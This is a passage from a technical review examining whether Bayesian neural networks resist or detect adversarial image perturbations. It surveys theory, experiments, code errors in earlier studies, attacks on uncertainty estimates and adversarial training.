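| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

At a maximum change of 0.1, the attack fooled the HMC network only 4 points more often than noise did, compared with 49 points for the ordinary network. At 0.2, the ordinary network was almost always wrong and, judging by entropy, nearly certain, while the HMC network's predictions had become less certain. However, noise alone fooled the HMC network more often than the ordinary one, so averaging did not make it more robust in every respect.

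These results are encouraging for the hypothesis, but the conditions were favourable. There were only three classes, and the images came from a decoder with two inputs, so the manifold was very simple. The attack also followed the gradient of one random setting at a time. An attacker with more computing power could average the gradients of many settings before each step to find a more accurate direction for fooling the averaged prediction.

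### How averaging could cancel an attack

That stronger attack would also fail if the gradients of different parameter settings cancelled one another. Carbone and colleagues argue mathematically that this should happen in the limit of a very large network and unlimited training data, if every setting in the posterior has zero loss on the whole data manifold. Small steps along the manifold then leave the loss at zero, so any nonzero gradient must be perpendicular to it. They show that for each setting with such a gradient at a given image, another setting fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient. With an uninformative prior, the two have equal weight, so the average gradient is zero.

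If the developer doesn't penalise large weights, the corner pixel's weight stays at its random starting value. An attacker who knows that the weight is −6 can ink the corner and turn a confident "1" into a "7". But a weight of +6 fits the data equally well and would require the opposite change, so the attacker can't raise the average loss of both networks with a small step in either direction. Inking the corner fully still changes the averaged prediction. If the other pixels give a logit gap of 4, the +6 network assigns "1" a probability of more than 99.9% and the −6 network assigns it 11.9%, for an average of 56.0%. The predicted label is still "1", but confidence falls sharply, as the hypothesis predicts.

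*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) extends the result using the link between infinitely wide networks and Gaussian processes. Averaging gives a gradient of zero even when an attacker could fool every sampled network separately. The proof assumes that the manifold is a flat subspace, which is unlikely for real images. Both papers also concern attacks that follow gradients from a point on the manifold. A zero gradient at that point doesn't rule out a confident error a short distance away, which an attacker might find by starting from a randomly altered image.

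### Adversarial inputs on the manifold

Neither argument applies if a network already makes errors on the data manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues found such errors in a synthetic problem where they knew the manifold exactly (*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, 2018). The inputs were points spread evenly over the surfaces of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to classify each point by which sphere it was on.

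A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. Gilmer and colleagues attacked it with a search that kept each altered point on its original sphere, and found errors close to typical points. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

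Gilmer and colleagues also proved that even a small error rate on a high-dimensional sphere puts most points close to an error. If a model is right on a fraction p of the inner sphere, with p at least one half, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an accuracy of 99% in 500 dimensions, this expression is about 0.10. The errors are furthest from other points, on average, when they all lie in a single cap around one pole. But nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is close to its equator, so a cap containing 1% of the surface has to reach almost that far.

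This disproves the general claim that adversarial inputs must lie off the manifold, but its relevance to photographs is less clear. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set containing 1% of MNIST images, at an average distance of 6.59 from the others. A real convolutional network had a similar error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance to its nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore doesn't force errors to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the bound as a warning about geometry, but probably not a full explanation of adversarial images.

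Gal and Smith reply that the network did not meet the first condition of their theorem. Rotating a point around the centre never changes which sphere it is on. A network with this symmetry built in would need only one training point from each sphere to determine the answer for every other point on the spheres. It could then have no adversarial inputs on the spheres, and a Bayesian version would also be uncertain away from them. They expect a Bayesian network without the symmetry to avoid confident errors too, but only by being uncertain about most new points on the spheres.

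The reply works for spheres, whose symmetry is known, but is weaker for photographs. The experiment also undermines Gal and Smith's suggestion of checking a network on test data, because the spheres network classified 20 million test points correctly and still had errors near most points.

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, tested whether parameter settings disagree about these errors. They used a simpler classifier, logistic regression on the squares of the 500 coordinates, and trained it on 1,000 points. Their most accurate Bayesian version used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of sampling methods that includes HMC. They then searched each sphere for the point with the most confident wrong prediction.

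| Method | Average confidence in the right class, new points | Highest confidence found in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 100.0% | 96.1% |
| Laplace approximation | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| Variational inference | 99.1% | 60.6% |
| MCMC | 97.6% | 55.8% |
| MCMC, prior that allows for symmetry | 100.0% | 34.1% |

With MCMC, confidence in the worst error fell from near certainty to slightly above 50%, while confidence on ordinary points fell by 2.4 points. This is strong evidence for averaging in this problem, where all the errors were on the manifold. Averaging helped because 1,000 training points had left the classifier's 500 weights undetermined. The loss of confidence on ordinary points was smaller than Gal and Smith's reply would suggest, probably because squaring the coordinates had already built in part of the symmetry.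 Bekasov and Murray eliminated this loss and further reduced confidence in the worst error by using a prior that allowed the weights to share a common value, as they do for a perfect sphere.

The ensemble did badly because each member was trained on a random resample of the same 1,000 points. When Bekasov and Murray trained a second ensemble in the same way, it still gave up to 95.7% confidence to the errors they had found for the first. A second MCMC sample gave at most 20.5% confidence to the errors found for the first sample. Carbone and colleagues' explanation is that resampled training sets differ along the data manifold, so the networks trained on them don't disagree away from it. This explanation fits photographs better than it fits the spheres, where Bekasov and Murray kept every error on the manifold.

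### Perturbations that use predictive features

A more serious objection is that the data may closely determine how the network responds to an adversarial change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain patterns that people can't see but that do predict the class. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps. An attacker can then alter these patterns with a small change, and the network responds as it learned to.

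They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker may make, δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Features that are useful but not robust are the ones that matter here. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks rely on them by training on images that look mislabelled:

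1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images alone and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The alterations must contain patterns that also predict the class in real photographs, because the new network did better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 63.3% when the researchers chose the new classes at random. It was still 43.7% in a harder version, where they chose the new class by a fixed rule so that any visible dog features consistently indicated the wrong class. A network trained on the original images reached 95.3%.

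The explanation also accounts for transfer, where an image made to fool one network fools others. Ilyas and colleagues reason that the patterns are a property of the data, so networks trained separately will learn similar ones. They do not discuss posteriors, but the same reasoning suggests that different parameter settings that fit the data would also use these patterns and predict the same wrong class. If so, mutual information would be low on such images, and averaging the predictions would have little effect.

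It holds only if the data also determine how much weight each pattern should have. Suppose a classifier computes its logit as ar + bs, where r is a visible feature and s is an invisible one. In every training image, r is 1 and s is 3 for the first class, and r is −1 and s is −3 for the second. If the data fix the logit at 4 for the first class, they require only that a + 3b = 4. The smallest weights that satisfy this are a = 0.4 and b = 1.2. If an attacker takes an image of the first class and changes only s, from 3 to −3, the logit becomes 0.4 − 3.6 = −3.2, and the classifier assigns the wrong class a probability of 96.1%.

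Other weights fit equally well, and some of them rely mostly on r. If the prior for each weight has a variance of 16, the logit for the altered image has a variance of 57.6 across the posterior, and MacKay's formula gives the wrong class a probability of only 65.9%. All the weight settings have access to both features, but they differ in which one determines the prediction when the features conflict. Real photographs probably constrain the weights more, because the two kinds of feature won't match perfectly in every training image. The more often the features differ, the less the predictions vary across the posterior, and the less averaging reduces confidence in the wrong class.

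Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial inputs may also have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns should be called useful, since if they were as good as natural features, a network should also be able to learn good general-purpose image representations from them alone.

### How often other networks are fooled too

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how many adversarial images use patterns that several networks share. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network and showed the altered images to four others with the same design and training but different random starts. They measured how far the four networks' average output moved, on a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 is the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 0 means the image exploits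 a quirk of the attacked network, which they call a "bug".

| Maximum change per pixel | Accuracy of attacked network | Successful attacks with a distance below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

With the smallest changes to the input, most successful attacks hardly affected the other networks, so averaging several networks would usually have kept the right answer. With changes of 8/255, almost every successful attack affected the other networks too, even though the attacker had not tried to fool them.

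Two further experiments support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues created images that fooled one network without changing the others' predictions. When they applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, the attacked network returned to the original class 85.7% of the time, compared with 4.5% for images from an ordinary attack. They also repeated the mislabelled-image experiment with these bugs. The new networks were 11.3% accurate with random classes and 7.8% accurate with the fixed rule, about the same as guessing, so the bugs contained almost no information about real classes.

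These findings are the closest available evidence for the inference about parameter settings, but they don't fully establish it. Crawford and colleagues assume that networks from different random starts learn the same features, and they warn that this assumption may fail where results vary widely between training runs. Four networks are also a small sample and may not represent the posterior. Most importantly, the measure uses the average output of the four networks, so a large distance doesn't show whether they agree on the wrong class. If an attack changed two networks' predictions from "dog" to "cat" and left the other two unchanged, the average would move a long way, but the networks would disagree and mutual information would be high.

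## Whether parameter uncertainty exposes adversarial inputs in tests

To work, a detector based on parameter uncertainty has to flag adversarial inputs more often than ordinary ones, even when the attacker knows about it. Most of the favourable results date from 2017 and 2018, when researchers tested Bayesian networks mainly on digits, often with attacks now considered weak.

### Early results on digits

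Li and Gal attacked networks trained on MNIST with the single-step method behind the panda example. Their ordinary network confidently mislabeled an altered 7 that still looked like a 7. Dropout networks also mislabeled such images, but their predictive entropy was high and kept rising as the changes grew. Li and Gal then tried an iterative attack, which makes many small changes in succession, to turn other digits into 0s. After 40 steps the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain, and by the time they became confident, the images looked like 0s to a person too. Li and Gal called these results initial and noted that some attacks deliberately keep the altered image close to the data.

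Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, argued that "class confidence by itself is an incomplete picture of uncertainty" and tested four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST. As their single-step attack grew stronger, accuracy fell quickly, while uncertainty rose as measured by predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio (the share of sampled parameter settings that don't predict the most commonly predicted class). Images made to fool a separate, ordinary network also fooled the Bayesian networks and increased their uncertainty.

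Random noise raised uncertainty much as adversarial images did, which Rawat and colleagues took to mean that the networks treat adversarial images as lying away from the training data. This fits the off-manifold hypothesis, but their closest comparison used attacks that could change every pixel by half its full range. Changes that large are easy to see, so the result is little evidence about subtle ones. One of the four networks was also highly confident about two kinds of noise.

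Feinman and colleagues (2017) proposed a detector based on the variance of a dropout network's predictions. Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detection methods, including this one. Smith and Gal describe the detector as a partial exception to the methods' general failure, but Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, say that Carlini and Wagner broke it. Both descriptions could be right if dropout made the attack harder without preventing it.

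Grosse and colleagues (2018) attacked both the labels and the uncertainty estimates of a Gaussian process classifier. Feng and colleagues credit them with being the first to show that an attacker can defeat Bayesian detection. Gaussian process classification needs approximations, so the attack doesn't show whether an exact posterior would have resisted it.

### The cats-and-dogs test

Many defences that worked on MNIST had failed on other data, so Smith and Gal tried photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network pre-trained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer, and averaged 20 runs for each photograph. For comparison, they used the same network with dropout switched off.

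The detector had to separate adversarial photographs from a mixture of unaltered photographs and ones with random noise added. An AUROC above 50% means adversarial photographs tended to receive higher uncertainty scores. The results below are for changes of up to 5 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack | AUROC, entropy without dropout | AUROC, entropy with dropout | AUROC, mutual information | Labels changed without dropout | Labels changed with dropout |
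|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 32.2% | 7.1% | 72.8% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Momentum iterative | 34.7% | 4.8% | 65.7% | 74.3% | 91.7% |
| Single-step | 43.9% | 42.6% | 55.7% | 51.7% | 56.3% |

Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information was useful. It performed moderately against the iterative attacks and hardly better than guessing against the single-step one. The entropy scores were far below 50% because the attacks made the network more confident than it was on ordinary photographs. A detector that flagged unusually low entropy would therefore have scored 92.9% against the basic iterative attack, better than mutual information. But an attacker could easily evade it by making the network's error less confident.

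Every attack Smith and Gal tested changed more labels with dropout than without it, so their results don't support their claim that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. Dropout also reduced the network's accuracy on this task, which may explain some of the difference.

The test covered only a small part of the parameter uncertainty. Smith and Gal applied dropout after the pre-trained layers, so all 20 runs used the same features.

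### Coding errors behind the favourable results

Feng and colleagues examined the published code for four studies that had reported favourable results, and found errors in all of them. Three errors affected the cats-and-dogs test:

- **Batch normalisation.** Some layers rescale their values using the average and spread of the images being processed together. This is normal in training, but in testing the network should use fixed values. Smith and Gal left the training setting on and processed clean, noisy and adversarial photographs separately, so the detector could pick up differences between the groups.
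- **Clipped noise images.** The code cut the pixel values of the noisy photographs to between 0 and 1, although the scale ran to 255. This destroyed most of the information in them and made them nearly identical, with very low mutual information.
- **Double softmax.** The attack software expected logits and applied softmax to them. The Bayesian network had already produced probabilities, so the software applied softmax a second time.

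The clipped images alone could account for the main result. Suppose half the non-adversarial photographs were noisy, and every noisy one had lower mutual information than every adversarial photograph. The detector's AUROC would then be 100% against the noisy half. If the overall AUROC were 72.8%, it would be only 45.6% against the clean half, slightly worse than guessing.

The double softmax weakened the attack itself. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 100% into 23.2% and zero into 8.5%. The attack software therefore works with much flatter probabilities than the network's real output, and these give it less guidance towards a confident error.

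When Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, the evidence for detection disappeared. They rejected the most uncertain photographs and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy stayed flat or fell as they rejected more, whereas it should have risen if the detector was removing adversarial photographs. Mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. A stronger attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2% and also fooled the detector. Feng and colleagues didn't calculate a corrected AUROC, so the 72.8% has no direct replacement.

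Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues wrote two of the other studies. They had argued that the gradients of different parameter settings should cancel, and they reported that Bayesian networks kept nearly all their accuracy on MNIST under attack. Their code also contained the double softmax, and it mistakenly averaged the gradients of separate networks instead of attacking the averaged prediction. Many of the gradients were exactly zero because the logits were so large. For instance, a logit gap of 200 gives the losing class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic.

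| Method | Unaltered digits | Single-step attack, reported | Single-step attack, corrected | Iterative attack, reported | Iterative attack, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | 97.35% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The accuracy originally reported for HMC under attack was slightly higher than what Feng and colleagues measured on unaltered digits, which suggests that the attack had almost no effect. The error was easy to miss because the theory also predicted an average gradient of zero, though from gradients cancelling out rather than from rounding.

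Feng and colleagues accept the mathematics for infinitely large networks with unlimited data, and object only to the claim that these experiments confirm that it holds for real networks.

The fourth study, by Zhang and colleagues (2021), added a penalty during training to make Bayesian networks more robust. Its code attacked a single randomly chosen network, even though the prediction was an average over networks, and used a step size far larger than the permitted change. With changes of up to 0.16 per pixel, accuracy on MNIST under an iterative attack was 11.38% with the original code and 4.22% with the corrected code. With changes of up to 0.3, accuracy fell from 3.64% to 0.04%.

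This criticism also bears on Gal and Smith's HMC study, whose attack likewise followed one random parameter setting at a time.

### Accuracy under a stronger attack

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks using HMC, dropout and two forms of variational inference. One form gives each weight an independent normal distribution. The other, function-space variational inference, chooses its approximation by comparing the functions the networks compute. The attacker knew the whole model, could sample from its posterior and targeted the averaged prediction. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where 1 is the full range of pixel values.

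| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.57% | 6.73% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.52% | 5.37% | 4.23% |
| Variational, independent weights | 0.64% | 5.50% | 5.25% |
| Variational, function-space | 0.60% | 5.45% | 5.18% |
| Ordinary network | 1.10% | 8.02% | 4.74% |

These are accuracies under an iterative attack, and random guessing would give 10%. The Bayesian networks had no meaningful advantage over the ordinary network, which did slightly better than all of them on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

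The single-step attack gave less consistent results. On CIFAR-10, the function-space network correctly classified 43.85% of the altered images, compared with 23.95% for the ordinary network. On MNIST, HMC scored lower than the ordinary network, at 21.44% against 37.18%. A researcher who tried only the single-step attack on CIFAR-10 could have concluded that averaging helps.

A change of 0.3 is large on MNIST, but Feng and colleagues also tested smaller changes and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks. Accuracy varied a lot, however, with the training settings and random initialization. They report that Blaas (2021) had earlier compared HMC with an ordinary network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no difference in robustness.

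These results count against the claim that averaging keeps the predicted label correct. They don't contradict the theorem about idealised networks, which allows wrong labels as long as the network isn't confident in them. Testing that prediction requires measuring how uncertain the network is when its label is wrong.

### Detection under a stronger attack

Feng and colleagues built test sets in which half the images were unaltered and half were adversarial. They ranked all the images by predictive entropy, rejected the most uncertain ones and measured accuracy on the rest. They computed the average selective accuracy by averaging this accuracy over every rejection rate from 0% to 99%.

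Suppose half the test images are adversarial, and the network classifies all of those wrongly and all the unaltered ones correctly. Accuracy is 50% before any rejections. Random rejection keeps it there, so the average is also 50%. A perfect detector rejects all the adversarial images first, and accuracy reaches 100% once half the images are gone. The worst possible detector rejects all the unaltered images first, and accuracy falls to zero at the same point.

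Feng and colleagues give 87.5% as the best possible average and 12.5% as the worst. These figures assume that accuracy changes in a straight line as the rejections increase, which is only approximately true. After a perfect detector has rejected 25 of 100 images, 50 of the remaining 75 are correct, so accuracy is 66.7%, whereas a straight line would give 75%. With r as the share of images rejected, the exact maximum is

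$$\int_0^{1/2} \frac{1/2}{1-r}\, dr + \frac{1}{2} = \frac{\ln 2}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \approx 84.7\%$$

and the exact minimum is 15.3%. The difference is small, but it helps in reading the results, because some scores that look slightly better than the worst case are in fact at the minimum.

Feng and colleagues used one attack that targeted only the label and another that also tried to lower the network's uncertainty.

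| Method | MNIST, label only | MNIST, label and uncertainty | Fashion-MNIST, label only | Fashion-MNIST, label and uncertainty | CIFAR-10, label and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% | 19.7% |
| Variational, independent weights | 35.3% | 20.3% | 30.7% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
| Variational, function-space | 38.8% | 17.5% | 30.9% | 24.2% | 20.1% |

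Every method except HMC did much worse than random rejection, even when the attack did not target uncertainty. The attack had still made these networks' uncertainty lower for the altered images than for many ordinary ones, so they rejected the ordinary ones first.

All four methods scored between 75.0% and 88.5% on MNIST against the single-step attack. Scores against this attack can exceed the 84.7% maximum because the networks still classified some of the altered images correctly. The early studies therefore seem to be right that uncertainty rises under single-step attacks on digits, but this doesn't hold for stronger attacks.

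HMC scored 60.2% on MNIST, clearly better than random, and 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST, worse than random but well above the minimum. Feng and colleagues summarise the table by saying that all the methods failed and came quite close to the worst possible score, which fits dropout and variational inference on CIFAR-10 but not these HMC results. In their discussion, they acknowledge that the other methods were less robust than HMC on tests that use uncertainty.

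The table also has no row for an ordinary network, so it doesn't show whether Bayesian averaging improved detection. It uses only predictive entropy, because Feng and colleagues had found no advantage in measuring epistemic uncertainty separately. An attack that lowers predictive entropy also limits mutual information, but ordinary images could still have less mutual information than adversarial ones. Using mutual information with HMC would have been a closer test of Smith and Gal's proposal.

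### Whether the approximations are to blame

Smith and Gal expected better approximations of the posterior to make networks harder to fool. HMC's higher detection scores give this explanation some support. Feng and colleagues also report the average negative log-likelihood, or cross-entropy loss, on the images that remain after rejection. Under the MNIST attack on both label and uncertainty, the loss was 4.45 for HMC and 10.03 for dropout, which correspond to typical probabilities for the correct label of 1.2% and 0.004%. Part of the gap may reflect HMC's lower confidence in general, since its loss was also higher on unaltered digits, at 0.20 compared with 0.00 for dropout.

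Other results don't fit the pattern of better approximations detecting more attacks. Feng and colleagues describe function-space variational inference as the state of the art for estimating uncertainty, yet it had the lowest score on MNIST under the same attack, 10 points below dropout. HMC also failed to keep the labels correct, and on Fashion-MNIST, rejecting inputs based on its uncertainty worked worse than rejecting them at random.

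The HMC network also may not have represented the posterior well. Feng and colleagues discarded the first 100 parameter settings and kept the next 100, simulating 20 steps of size 0.001 for each. If the random pushes had a variance of 1, a common choice, a weight that the data leave undetermined would typically move by about 0.02 between recorded settings and drift by about 0.2 over 100 settings. The corner pixel's weight, with a prior variance of 16, should vary by about 4. A sample this short would miss almost all the uncertainty about such a weight, so the description of HMC as a gold standard probably doesn't fit this run.

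They used only 10,000 of MNIST's training images for HMC, to save memory. They report the resulting network's accuracy as around 96% in the appendix but 99.26% in the main results, and do not explain the difference.

A stronger attack on HMC may also have been possible. The attack used 10 parameter settings at a time, while the network averaged 100 for its predictions. Feng and colleagues saw no need for more because the attack already destroyed accuracy, but a larger sample might have lowered HMC's detection score further. A longer HMC run combined with a stronger attack could raise or lower the score.

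Feng and colleagues note that their HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters and leave open whether larger ones would be robust. The evidence against dropout and variational inference, which developers can use on large networks, is much clearer, because both methods failed on all three datasets. The hypothesis that an accurate posterior would expose adversarial inputs has not been ruled out, but mainly because the tests of it have been too small and too short to settle the question.

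### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An attacker may care only about the model's uncertainty, not the label. If a developer relies on high uncertainty to reject unfamiliar inputs, an attacker who lowers that uncertainty could get those inputs accepted. Feng and colleagues tested this by mixing equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and attacking only the unfamiliar ones.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Method | Average selective accuracy, no attack | Average selective accuracy, iterative attack |
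|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Variational, function-space | 84.1% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.5% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Variational, function-space | 80.5% | 15.2% |

Without an attack, detection on MNIST was almost perfect. After the attack, the CIFAR-10 networks received the minimum score, rejecting nearly every familiar photograph before any of the altered house numbers. HMC again did better than the other methods, but slightly worse than random rejection. The single-step attack barely affected the CIFAR-10 networks, which scored 75.3% with dropout and 78.2% with the function-space method.

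Feng and colleagues cite similar attacks on methods that don't depend on a posterior over one network's parameters. Zeng and colleagues (2022) caused deep ensembles, Gaussian processes and a method based on radial basis functions to fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) raised uncertainty on correctly classified images and lowered it on misclassified ones, for both ordinary and dropout networks. These results suggest that the weakness isn't specific to Bayesian methods and that switching to another kind of score wouldn't be enough to avoid it.

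Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed attacks on either a single number, such as the average prediction, or the whole predictive distribution. They tested a small variational network trained on MNIST, using notMNIST images of the letters A to J as unfamiliar inputs. Before the attack, most digits had low entropy and most letters had high entropy. Small changes to the digits raised their entropy so much that the network became nearly useless for recognising unfamiliar images. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but changes of the same overall size still removed most of the difference in entropy between letters and digits.

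Raising entropy may be easier than lowering it because an attacker only needs an image on which the class is unclear or the parameter settings disagree. Lowering it requires nearly all the settings to become confident in the same class. If a system passes uncertain cases to a person, an attacker can still do harm by making ordinary inputs look uncertain and overloading the system with false alarms.

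Arce and colleagues also attacked models with more accurate posteriors. One was a Bayesian network with three hidden units that predicted a wine's quality from its measured properties. They sampled its posterior with a form of HMC, which should work much better on a network this small than on an image classifier. Altering a wine's declared measurements raised the predicted probability that its quality exceeded 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 90%. They also meant to increase the variance of the prediction, and the attack did so.

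One test used linear regression, where the posterior can be calculated exactly. On a dataset of California house prices, the attacker tried to move each prediction to twice the average value in the training data. A small change to the inputs reduced the typical distance between the predictions and this target from 2.27 to 0.36. An exact posterior evidently doesn't stop an attacker from steering the average prediction.

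These cases, however, damage the Bayesian argument less than a misread digit does. A person can see that a slightly altered 7 is still a 7, so a confident prediction of "1" is plainly wrong. But a wine that really had the declared measurements might deserve the higher score, in which case the fault would lie with the false measurements, not the model. In another regression example, Arce and colleagues tried to increase the variance of a linear model's predictions, and most of the changes moved inputs away from the training data, where a posterior should be more uncertain.

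An attacker doesn't always need full knowledge of the model. In the wine example, Arce and colleagues prepared attacks on a network of one design and used them against a network of another. When the target was the average prediction, these attacks worked almost as well as those prepared with knowledge of the design. Attacks prepared with only a third of the training data were weaker but still fairly effective.

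### Training Bayesian networks against attacks

The best-established defence for ordinary networks is adversarial training, in which developers find harmful changes to the training inputs and train the network to classify the altered versions correctly. Feng and colleagues say that, after nearly a decade of research, only defences based on this method have held up against changes of the usual sizes. They also cite a proof by Tramèr (2022) that a reliable detector of adversarial inputs could be converted into a robust classifier, although the conversion takes an impractical amount of computation. Claiming to detect attacks reliably without adversarial training is therefore about as ambitious as claiming to classify them correctly.

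Combining adversarial training with a distribution over parameters has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues (2018) expected random parameters to make adversarial training more effective, but Zimmermann (2019) found that much of the robustness disappeared when the attack accounted for the randomness. Uchendu and colleagues (2021) reported small improvements. Doan and colleagues (2022) observed that the combination could make the distribution collapse onto a single peak, which removes the disagreement that detection depends on. They proposed a different training objective to prevent this.

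Wicker and colleagues (2021) changed the training objective to obtain networks with guaranteed robustness. Feng and colleagues found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in Wicker and colleagues' code too. An HMC network's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 40% under the original attack and about 6% under the corrected one.

Feng and colleagues have a more basic objection to several of these methods. Bayes' rule gives the posterior for the observed data. If training replaces those data with adversarial versions that depend on the current parameters, the resulting distribution no longer approximates the original model's posterior. It may still be useful, but the original reason for using its spread to measure epistemic uncertainty no longer applies.

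Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, address this problem by including the attacker in the model. They describe the attacker by a probability distribution over altered inputs x′, given the original input x and the parameters ω. During training, each parameter setting is judged by how well it predicts the label on average over these altered inputs. The posterior is then

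$$p(\omega \mid D) \propto p(\omega) \prod_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{x' \mid x_i,\, \omega}\left[\, p(y_i \mid x', \omega) \,\right]$$

Standard adversarial training is a special case in which the attacker always makes one particular change and the developer keeps a single parameter setting. The general version produces a true posterior, but for a model that includes the developer's assumptions about attackers.

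In the corner-pixel example, suppose the developer assumes that an attacker inks the corner half the time and that this never changes the correct label. For an image of a 1 with a logit gap of 4, a corner weight of zero gives the correct label an average probability of 98.2%, and a weight of −6 gives it 55.1%. After ten such images, the probability of a weight of −6 relative to a weight of zero has fallen by a factor of about 300, whereas ordinary training data could never have distinguished the two weights.

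The averaged prediction for an image with an inked corner therefore becomes more robust and more confident. The added confidence comes from the developer's assumption, not from any observed image. If ink in the corner did sometimes indicate a 7, the network would be confidently wrong about those images.

Arce and colleagues also describe a defence that leaves training unchanged. When a possibly altered input arrives, the system infers which original inputs could have produced it and averages the predictions for them. A simple version weights every training example by the probability that an attacker would have turned it into the observed input. This requires keeping the entire training set, and for many realistic attacks nobody can calculate that probability. For these reasons, they consider the training-time defence more practical. They also report that training against a distribution of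 attacks can protect against kinds of attack the developer did not include.

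## Whether disagreement between parameter settings is the uncertainty that matters

Even exact marginalisation over parameters depends on the model family and prior the developer chose. If no member of the family is right, its members may all agree on a wrong answer. If the prior is too permissive, they may disagree about things that have no bearing on the answer. Some critics also object to mutual information itself, regardless of the family and prior.

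### A straight line for a curved boundary

Misspecification means that no parameter setting in the chosen family matches the truth. Suppose each input has two features. The first, x₁, is 0 in 10% of inputs, −1 in 45% and 1 in 45%. The second, x₂, is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the value of x₁. The true boundary between classes A and B is a curve that dips in the middle:

| | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 |
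|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1 | B | B | B |
| x₂ = 0 | A | B | A |

A random 10% of the labels are flipped from those in the table. A linear classifier computes the logit for class B as b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The left and right sides are symmetric, so with enough data w₁ settles at zero and the boundary becomes a horizontal line. The classifier can then only match the share of class B in each row. In the bottom row that share is 18% (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), so b settles at −1.52. At the dip, where both features are 0, the classifier gives class B a probability of 18%, although 90% of the inputs there are labeled B.

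Almost all the posterior's weight ends up close to this one wrong line. About half of n training examples fall in the bottom row, which gives b a posterior variance s² of about 1/(0.18 × 0.82 × n/2). When the variance is small, mutual information at the dip is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{2}\, s^2 = \frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{0.18 \times 0.82 \times n/2} = \frac{1}{n}$$

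The disagreement between parameter settings falls from 0.005 nats after 200 examples to 0.00005 after 20,000, but the prediction's error, measured by the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the prediction, stays near 1.24 nats.

Whether this error counts as epistemic depends on the definition. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes epistemic uncertainty as a property of the posterior that increases as the posterior becomes less concentrated. There is almost no epistemic uncertainty at the dip under this definition. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use a broader definition that includes the gap between the best available predictor and the truth, which makes nearly the whole error epistemic.

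### Weights that the data never constrain

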